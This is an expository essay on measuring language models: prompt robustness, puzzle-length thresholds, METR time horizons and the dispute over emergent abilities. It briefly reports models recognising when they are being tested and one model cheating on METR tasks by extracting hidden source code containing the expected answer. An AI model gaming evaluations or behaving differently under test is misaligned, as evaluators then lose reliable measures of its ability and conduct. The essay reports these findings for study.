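If hard questions cause most of the instability, models should become more stable as they improve. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question had 24 versions, with changes such as paraphrases, different examples and random added text. They called a model robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

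Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since a model that is nearly always right must usually give the same answer. But the models were more consistent than their accuracy alone would predict. A model with an independent 96% chance of being right in each of the 24 versions would be right in all of them only 0.96²⁴ ≈ 38% of the time. On a set of film reviews where the models scored 95% to 97%, they gave the same answer in all versions for 81% to 94% of the questions.

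*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 132,000 variations and found that prompts with higher average scores were also more stable when their style changed.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could pay less attention to robustness because it will come with better performance, which seems too optimistic. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two of their models differed by one point in performance, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. The study also left out closed models and deliberate attacks. Even 94% robustness means a change of wording or settings can alter one answer in 17, which could be unacceptable in medicine.

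Their result is compatible with the cipher experiments because paraphrasing a prompt doesn't change the correct answer, whereas shuffling a sentence creates a new problem for the same procedure. The model o3-mini appears to have mastered shift ciphers on ordinary words, and it would probably handle many paraphrases of the instructions. It could still fail to decode "otters" in a sentence where "others" seems more likely.

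### The case for prompting as a science

Holtzman and Tan argue that experiments like these deserve the same respect as research on a model's internal parts. They compare large language models to a newly discovered alien species. People could learn how the aliens reason by playing card games with them as well as by dissecting them. Claims about prompts are also falsifiable, since anyone can test whether "let's think step by step" raises maths scores on other questions and models. Holtzman and Tan see the two approaches as complementary, because researchers can use prompting to find what needs explaining and internal analysis to look for the mechanism.

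The cipher work supports the use of these prompt experiments. Without access to GPT-4's internals, Prabhakar and colleagues found signs that the model moved letters in both directions. Confirming this would require looking inside the model, because a different process could produce the same errors.

A common objection is that prompts are brittle, so a result may depend more on a minor detail, such as a comma, than on the model's general behaviour. Holtzman and Tan reply that models have little context and have to infer a lot from small cues, and that researchers can use this sensitivity to find out which cues matter. This is a good answer for the Celsius example, where the extra words pointed to a familiar use of the formula. It is less convincing for alternating capitals, which have no bearing on how to multiply. Either way, brittleness strengthens the case for testing several wordings,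 since one prompt can't show whether an effect is general.

Critics also worry that researchers can keep trying prompts until one gives a flattering score. Holtzman and Tan answer that the problem is too little optimisation. If a better prompt gives a better result, the model can do the task with that prompt, just as a program's speed depends on both the program and the hardware. This argument supports claims about what a model can do at its best, but the best measured score can still be too high by chance. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on 200 questions, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 50%. Each measured score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score around 57% by luck alone. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Comparisons between models also need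 equal effort on prompts, or a model may win only because its developer tried more of them.

The last objection is that findings don't transfer between models. Holtzman and Tan point out that few-shot prompting and chain of thought work across many families of large models, and that testing a finding on other models helps separate general effects from quirks. But these techniques are famous partly because they transferred, so they can't show how often findings do. Leidinger and colleagues' results suggest that exact wordings usually don't transfer, though broader rules have transferred better. The effect of likely answers appeared in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1, and Prabhakar and colleagues saw similar trends in Claude 3 and Llama 3.1.

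### Models that recognise a test

Holtzman and Tan also say that language models are easier to study than people because they "do not suffer from observer effects", whereas people often act differently when they know that someone is watching. The claim is right in one respect. Unlike a psychologist working with human volunteers, researchers can start every trial with a fresh copy of the model, which won't get tired or remember the previous trial unless the prompt includes it.

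But models can often tell from the prompt that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the people they asked. Models were more accurate on transcripts of a model using tools than on transcripts of ordinary chats.

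A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or act differently when it does. Recognising a test probably makes little difference to how a model handles ciphers, since it has no obvious reason to decode "otters" differently in a test. It matters more for honesty or obedience, because a model might have learned from training that examiners reward good conduct.

An evaluator could measure how a model's behaviour changes when a scenario looks like a test by running the same scenario with and without a clue that it is one. However, it is hard to change only the clue. For example, Anthropic's more realistic situations for Petri also made opportunities for misconduct less obvious, so a change in behaviour could have come from either difference. Adding the sentence "this is a test" to half the prompts would be a cleaner change, but it would measure the effect of telling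 the model, which might already have identified the scenario as a test in the other half.

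## Experiments that raise length or difficulty until a model fails

Changing one feature of a prompt can show that the feature matters, but a single change rarely shows at what point a model starts to fail. To find that point, evaluators choose something they can count, such as the number of disks in a puzzle, and increase it until the model fails. MirrorCode does this with increasingly large programs. Test designers don't have to guess which level will be too hard for future models, because they can generate harder items as needed.

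### Estimating a threshold

A program generates many items at each level, and the evaluator plots the share that the model gets right. A common way to summarise the plot is to fit an S-shaped logistic curve to it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βx

Here p is the chance of success at level x, α sets how well the model does at the easy end, and β sets how fast success falls. The chance of success is 50% at the threshold, x = α/β. With α = 6 and β = 1, the threshold is level 6, and success falls from 88% at level 4 to 12% at level 8. With α = 18 and β = 3, the threshold is still level 6, but success falls from 95% at level 5 to 5% at level 7. Only the second curve comes close to a sharp transition, so the evaluator should report the steepness as well as the threshold.

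Estimating both numbers reliably requires enough items near the threshold. With 25 items per level, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 10 points, so a drop from 60% to 40% between neighbouring levels could easily be chance. An item near the threshold, which the model has a 50% chance of solving, gives about five times as much information about the curve's position as an easier item it has a 95% chance of solving. Evaluators don't know at the start where the threshold is, so it makes sense to try a few items at every level and then add more where the results are mixed.

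### How small errors compound

Success can fall steeply along a scale of length even if the model works in the same way throughout. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the answer. The chance of completing the task is then pⁿ. A model that is 99% accurate per step will complete 90% of 10-step tasks, 50% of 69-step tasks and 5% of 300-step tasks. The length at which success falls to 50% is

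n = log(0.5) / log(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success is 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Each time the error rate falls to a tenth, the model can handle tasks ten times as long. The last three models in the table would all score near the ceiling on a benchmark of single steps, so evaluators might call it saturated while the differences that matter for long tasks were still growing.

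The same arithmetic applies when the length is fixed and the models improve. On 10-step tasks, raising accuracy per step from 80% to 95% increases the success rate from 11% to 60%. Someone who saw only whole-task scores might think the better model had acquired a new ability. This is one of the issues in the dispute over sudden gains with model size.

A steep curve alone doesn't prove that a model has changed how it works. A better check is to measure accuracy per step on short tasks and use it to predict success on long ones. If accuracy per step is constant, success falls from 90% to 10% over a 22-fold increase in length, whatever that accuracy is. If success falls that far when the length only doubles, either errors are becoming more frequent or something else is causing failures, such as a limit on how much the model can write.

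### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used puzzles because they couldn't interpret reasoning models' scores on ordinary maths tests. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, a school mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the 2025 one. The older problems may have leaked into the models' training data.

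In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, Blocks World and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides, and in Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

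The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the moves one by one. Shojaee and colleagues gave each model 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a similar model that doesn't reason at length.

On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more before answering. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, even though most were well below their token limit.

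Compounding errors could account for part of the collapse. The table shows what would happen on the Tower of Hanoi if a model's accuracy per move stayed constant.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

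DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. If its accuracy per move were constant, 18.2% on eight disks would imply about 3% on nine, and a model with that success rate would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time. Constant accuracy per move could therefore explain the final drop to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are harder to explain this way. It was almost perfect on five disks, which suggests an accuracy of about 99.9% per move, yet with eight or more disks, nearly all the solutions it considered while reasoning were wrong.

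Comparing different puzzles also suggests that length alone doesn't explain the failures. Claude could make around 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing it went wrong after about four moves of an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare online, so models may have seen few of them in training. This resembles the cipher results, where GPT-4 did much better with familiar shifts.

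The most surprising result came from putting the solution method in the prompt. Following a method should be easier than discovering one, but the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The models may already have known the method for the Tower of Hanoi, which is in many programming textbooks, in which case being told it would not help. That explanation is less convincing for Checker Jumping, which is less well known.

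### Objections and retests

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the tests. Lawsen, who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, pointed out that long solutions may not fit within a model's output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution 82,000, more than the 64,000 allowed. But most models had failed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen responds that models sometimes choose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

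Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first illegal move usually came long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. A model that had just stopped early would have left a short list of legal moves, so the illegal moves are good evidence that many failures were real mistakes. The researchers also removed towers of more than 12 disks from the experiment.

Their reply about compounding errors is weaker. They made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token, and it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. They conclude that random token choices did not cause the collapse. But a model's most likely move can also be wrong, and an error rate of one in 100 moves would compound just the same. The test also showed that a breaking point can depend heavily on settings. In Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at four blocks when it always chose the most likely token, and at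 30 when it chose partly at random.

Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, yet the scoring program had marked models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. This removes the meaningless results, but the reported collapse remains because most models had already failed at three pairs.

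In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the River Crossing test with only solvable puzzles, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. The number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty, so this doesn't clearly refute the original result. Puzzles that large need a bigger boat. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back to fetch the next, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. Solving the puzzle for 100 pairs means repeating that pattern, which may be easier than solving it for three pairs with two seats. On the Tower of Hanoi, the same researchers found that models still failed at around eight disks when they worked through the puzzle in stages.

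Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise success rate. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, and say they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves. Both tests are reasonable, but asking for a program tests whether a model can solve the puzzle with code, while asking for the list of moves tests how reliably it can follow a long procedure without help.

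All these breaking points were measured on models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to where current models fail. The 2026 study of puzzles with strict rules, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found a similarly fast drop.

### Following a plan for hundreds of steps

A model that fails a long puzzle may have planned badly or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates the two by supplying the plan. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At each turn, it gets one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. No step requires insight, so failures must come from carrying out the steps.

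Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single turn. The compounding formula predicts this large difference, which a benchmark of short questions can miss. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, whereas the formula assumes it stays constant.

One cause was the models' own mistakes. The researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors, and found that models made more mistakes at a later turn when the record contained more errors. This may be because a language model continues the kind of text it is given, so a record full of errors makes further errors more likely. Larger models still showed the effect, but training models to reason before answering largely removed it. Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in one turn. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000, which is about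 the number of moves needed to solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi.

This effect can't explain a model's first mistake, so it matters little when one error already makes the whole answer wrong. It matters more for an agent that works for hours and can correct itself, because every mistake left in its record may make the next more likely. If so, an evaluator who measures accuracy on fresh, short tasks will be too optimistic about long ones.

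### Logic puzzles with a known hard region

Longer puzzles are usually harder too, so it is difficult to tell whether length or difficulty caused a failure. Random 3-SAT puzzles help separate the two because making them longer doesn't always make them harder. Each puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions called clauses. A clause gives a value for each of three variables and requires at least one to match, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The solver has to find values that satisfy every clause or say that none exist. For a fixed number of variables, the hardest puzzles tend to have an intermediate number of clauses.

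What matters is the number of clauses per variable. A random clause rules out one-eighth of all possible assignments, so with n variables and m clauses, the average number of solutions is 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. For 20 variables:

| Clauses | Clauses per variable | Average number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 85 | 4.25 | 12 |
| 160 | 8 | 0.0006 |

A random 3-SAT puzzle with few clauses per variable has many solutions, and they are easy to find. With many clauses, contradictions soon appear, and a solver can quickly establish that no solution exists. Near 4.267 clauses per variable, a large random puzzle is equally likely to have a solution or not. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) calls the area around this threshold the hard region and the areas on either side easy. The average number of solutions at the threshold is above one, even though half the puzzles have none, because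 the others tend to have many.

The prompt gets longer with every clause, but the puzzle gets easier again beyond the threshold. If a model's accuracy falls near 4.267 and then recovers, the longer prompt can't have caused the fall. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) reports that models' accuracy dropped substantially on the harder puzzles. It also reports that DeepSeek-R1 did best and, unlike the other models, showed signs of having learned to search for solutions properly.

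A dip in the middle can also come from a shortcut. If the model only has to say whether a solution exists, it can answer "yes" when there are few clauses and "no" when there are many. It will be right almost every time at both ends of the scale and half the time at the threshold, without solving anything. For solvable puzzles, an evaluator can rule this out by asking for the solution, which a program can check quickly. For puzzles near the threshold, it also helps to choose equal numbers with and without solutions at each length, so that the number of clauses doesn't reveal the answer.

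### Adding examples until behaviour switches

Evaluators can also lengthen the prompt by adding examples one at a time and recording what the model does after each. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) did this with series of coin flips. When the prompt contained a short series, models from the GPT-3.5 family continued it with flips that looked random. If the series kept repeating a pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, the models at some point switched abruptly to repeating the pattern.

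Neither behaviour is a mistake, so a benchmark score wouldn't register the switch. Nor does the sharpness show that something in the model suddenly changed. Suppose the model weighs two explanations, that the flips are random and that they follow a particular pattern. If they are random, each new flip has a 50% chance of fitting the pattern. If they follow it, the chance is 100%. By Bayes' rule, every flip that fits doubles the odds in favour of the pattern:

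odds after k flips = initial odds × 2ᵏ

If the model initially assigns the pattern a probability of one in a million, the two explanations are about equally likely after 20 flips, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The pattern's probability is about 1.5% after 14 flips and 98.5% after 26, so nearly all of the visible change happens within 12 flips, even though each flip adds the same amount of evidence.

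Experiments can test this explanation. If a different instruction makes the pattern eight times less likely at the start, the switch should come three flips later, since 2³ = 8. If the instruction doesn't affect when the switch comes, or the switch always comes after the same number of repetitions whatever the pattern, the model is probably doing something else. The evaluator has to estimate the initial odds from a separate set of prompts, because odds chosen afterwards can make the formula fit a switch at any point.

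Eric Bigelow and colleagues tested a more elaborate version in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). Their formula closely predicted how models' behaviour changed as the number of examples grew. It also covered steering, or altering the numbers inside a model while it runs. In their account, steering changes the initial odds and examples add evidence, so a small change in either can switch the model from one behaviour to another when the odds are close to even. Evaluators can use such a formula to choose which prompts to test, instead of adding examples until the behaviour changes.

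### METR's time horizon

A threshold measured in disks or clauses applies to only one kind of puzzle. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person, so it can put very different tasks on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

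Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits the logistic curve to the results. In this curve, x is the base-2 logarithm of the human time, so each increase of 1 in x doubles the task length. If α is 4.2, β is 0.6 and time is in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The same curve reaches 80% success at only 26 minutes, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily be trusted with two-hour tasks.

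A model does not have an even chance of success on every task at its time horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is therefore only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer ones. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows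 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. Their calculation doesn't use the models' release dates, so they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### When too few tasks are left unsolved

To fit a threshold, evaluators need tasks on both sides of it. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the number that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's threshold from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had to estimate times for the rest. METR (2026) noted in March that no task was longer than 30 hours.

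That improvement disappeared within weeks, when METR tested the next model. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the near-saturation of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but about a dozen of them, so it failed too few to estimate precisely the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

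In a simplified example, a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the 31 long tasks all take 16 hours, β is 0.5, and a model solves 60% of them. Its curve reaches 50% at a horizon of about 28 hours, which is longer than nearly every task in the collection. If the model solves three more of the 31, its score rises to about 70% and its horizon to 52 hours. Luck, a bug in the scoring program or a poor estimate of the human time could change the results on those three tasks.

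The problem also affects shorter horizons. An informal estimate put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at 150 minutes on questions it must answer without written reasoning. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes when the analysis added imaginary tasks of 2 to 96 hours and counted them all as failures, even though the model and its real answers were the same.

In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts (METR, 2026).

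| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for someone who wants the work done properly. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the 11.3 hours may underestimate its ability. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so the upper bound in that row is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

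### The November 2026 update

METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its new results for public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would grow tenfold in a year. In January, Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours.

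The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, which makes the exact horizons less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would change it. This could happen if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

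Adding longer tasks to a test does not make it cover more kinds of work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, and the agents it tested did worse on messier work. Faisal reports a comparison by the writer Ramez Naam, based on internal data from Google and OpenAI, in which models reached 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's chart were more than 30 times as long in both cases. Real work differs from METR's tasks in so many ways that the comparison cannot show which differences explain the gap.

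In the new collection, METR included a few tasks that depend on judgement. One asked models to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff rated Claude Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Still, they did not consider any of the designs good enough to use.

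## Sudden gains with model size and the dispute over whether they are real

METR varies the length of a task and keeps the model the same. Researchers studying emergent abilities instead keep the prompts fixed, give them to models of increasing size, and look for a point where the score jumps from chance to well above it. Test authors can't predict such a jump from the smaller models' scores alone.

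### Jumps from chance

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of these jumps from earlier research. One came from a BIG-Bench arithmetic task that tested three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, with two solved examples in the prompt. The smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the rise came at 68 billion. The ability to add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers appeared only in the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

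Three model families showed a similar pattern on MMLU. Gopher and Chinchilla are DeepMind models, and the table gives training computation in units of 10²² arithmetic operations.

| Family | Largest model at chance | Its training computation | Smallest model above chance | Its training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters | 2.3 | 175 billion parameters | 31 |
| Gopher | 7 billion | 1.3 | 280 billion | 55 |
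| Chinchilla | 7 billion | 0.8 | 70 billion | 56 |

None of the families has a model between the two sizes in its row. Gopher's score could have jumped at one size or risen steadily over a fortyfold range of sizes, and the graph would look the same. Part of the apparent sharpness therefore comes from how few models the developers trained.

### A failure blamed on the model's design

In the Word in Context (WiC) benchmark, a model reads two sentences that contain the same word, such as "bank", and decides whether the word means the same thing in both. Guessing scores 50%, and even the largest GPT-3 did no better when the prompt contained one solved example.

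Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did poorly at comparing two sentences because it reads text only from left to right. Such comparisons seem to require looking back and forth, and a bidirectional model can use the words on both sides of a gap, so the researchers suggested training one of similar size.

PaLM later beat chance on WiC without being bidirectional. Its 62-billion-parameter version, which took about as much computation to train as GPT-3, was at chance, but its 540-billion-parameter version was clearly above it. Wei and colleagues use this as a warning about reading too much into a failure. PaLM's result shows that GPT-3's failure was poor evidence that models of its type couldn't do the task. It doesn't prove that the design was irrelevant, because a bidirectional model might have succeeded at a smaller size.

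### Thresholds that move

The size at which an ability appears can vary from one model family to another. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may be responsible, but nobody had tested these factors separately.

The model size at which an ability appears also depends on the prompt. In the models of that time, asking for a chain of thought helped with maths word problems only above roughly 100 billion parameters (the smallest model to benefit was a LaMDA with 68 billion). In smaller models, it made no difference or made the answers worse. An evaluator who tested the larger models only with direct questions would have placed the threshold for these problems too high. Training models to follow instructions at first worsened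 the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved it at around 100 billion, but another team soon got it to work in an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design.

Much smaller models can now do many of these tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it was trained on more text, with better filtering. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen2.5-1.5B, which beats chance on MMLU with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Developers also train models with only a few billion parameters to write a chain of thought, so the old size threshold for that technique no longer holds.

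The threshold varies less between model families when it is measured in training computation rather than parameters. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenLLaMA models at many points during training. The 7-billion-parameter version beat chance on MMLU by the end, and the first model to do so had used about 5 × 10²² operations. That is more than any failing model in the table had used and less than any successful one. A single threshold near 5 × 10²² operations would therefore fit all four families, even though the smallest successful model ranges across them from 7 billion to 280 billion parameters.

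### The scoring-rule explanation

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts with a model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. As a family of models grows, the loss usually falls smoothly. For a model with N parameters, they write

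loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−loss). If the answer has L tokens and errors are independent, exact match gives

score = p^L

while the average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). Exact match multiplies the probabilities together, as in the earlier calculation of how small errors compound on long tasks.

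Suppose that the answer has five digits, each a separate token, and that the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | Loss per digit | Each digit right | Whole answer right | Average wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.4 | 9% | 0.0006% | 4.5 |
| 1 billion | 1.2 | 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 10 billion | 0.6 | 55% | 5% | 2.3 |
| 100 billion | 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 1.3 |
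| 1 trillion | 0.15 | 86% | 47% | 0.7 |

The number of wrong digits falls by roughly one with each step up in model size until the largest models. Under exact match, the two smallest models look incapable and the ability seems to appear somewhere above 10 billion parameters. A short test makes this worse, because the model with 1 billion parameters has a 78% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, whereas it would get about 25 right on 10,000.

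Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument in three ways. They first gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four models from the GPT-3 family. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy showed the familiar jump with model size when answers had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by counting the token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct each answer, the improvement became smooth. When they added more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. These results are strong evidence about arithmetic, since the models stayed the same and only the scoring or the number of questions changed.

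They also looked for jumps under BIG-Bench's 39 main scoring rules and found signs of them under at most five. On a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, exact match and a multiple-choice rule accounted for more than 92% of the abilities. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the two rules were. If 85% of all BIG-Bench tasks used one of them, 92% would hardly be surprising. Stronger evidence came from tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped. The jumps disappeared when these tasks were rescored with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities that the model gives to each option.

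Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks appeared to gain the ability suddenly. This shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. The researchers state that they are not claiming emergent abilities are impossible in language models.

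### Jumps on multiple-choice tests

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier and found it incomplete. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and saw it improve in small models whose scores were still near chance, as the scoring-rule argument predicts. But on three tasks with written answers, the jump remained under rules that give partial credit, such as the overlap measures ROUGE and BLEU.

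Those rules are a poor check because, as Schaeffer and colleagues show, both can also exaggerate small differences. BLEU normally looks for matching runs of up to four words. The answer "hello there general" scores zero even against an identical reference because it is too short to contain a run of four.

Multiple-choice tests are a more serious problem for the scoring-rule argument. MMLU and WiC require only one choice per question, so errors can't multiply over a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a sharp threshold. On a question with two options, a model gets no credit for giving the correct option a probability of 49% and full credit for giving it 51%.

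That explains a jump on one question but not on a whole test. If a thousand questions cross the 50% line at widely different model sizes, the average score will rise gradually. For the average to jump, many questions have to cross at about the same size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

### A threshold in training loss

To study these cases, Du and colleagues compared models by their loss on the training text instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

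On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K maths problems. Every model scored at chance on these four until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its scores began to rise. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this training text and this way of splitting it into tokens.

The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on the two exams with a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option. Snell and colleagues also found a threshold on MMLU with a score based on probabilities. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Under this score, models did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not real progress. On a four-option test whose correct answers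 are evenly spread across the options, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 shows progress.

This objection could undo one of the mirage paper's main results. Du and colleagues re-examined four of the tasks on which the Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps, and concluded that only the largest model had done better than guessing. They had to assume how the scores had been adjusted for the number of options, so this conclusion is less secure than those from their own experiments. But it fits an observation by Wei and colleagues. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together as LaMDA grew, and separated only at the size where accuracy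 rose sharply.

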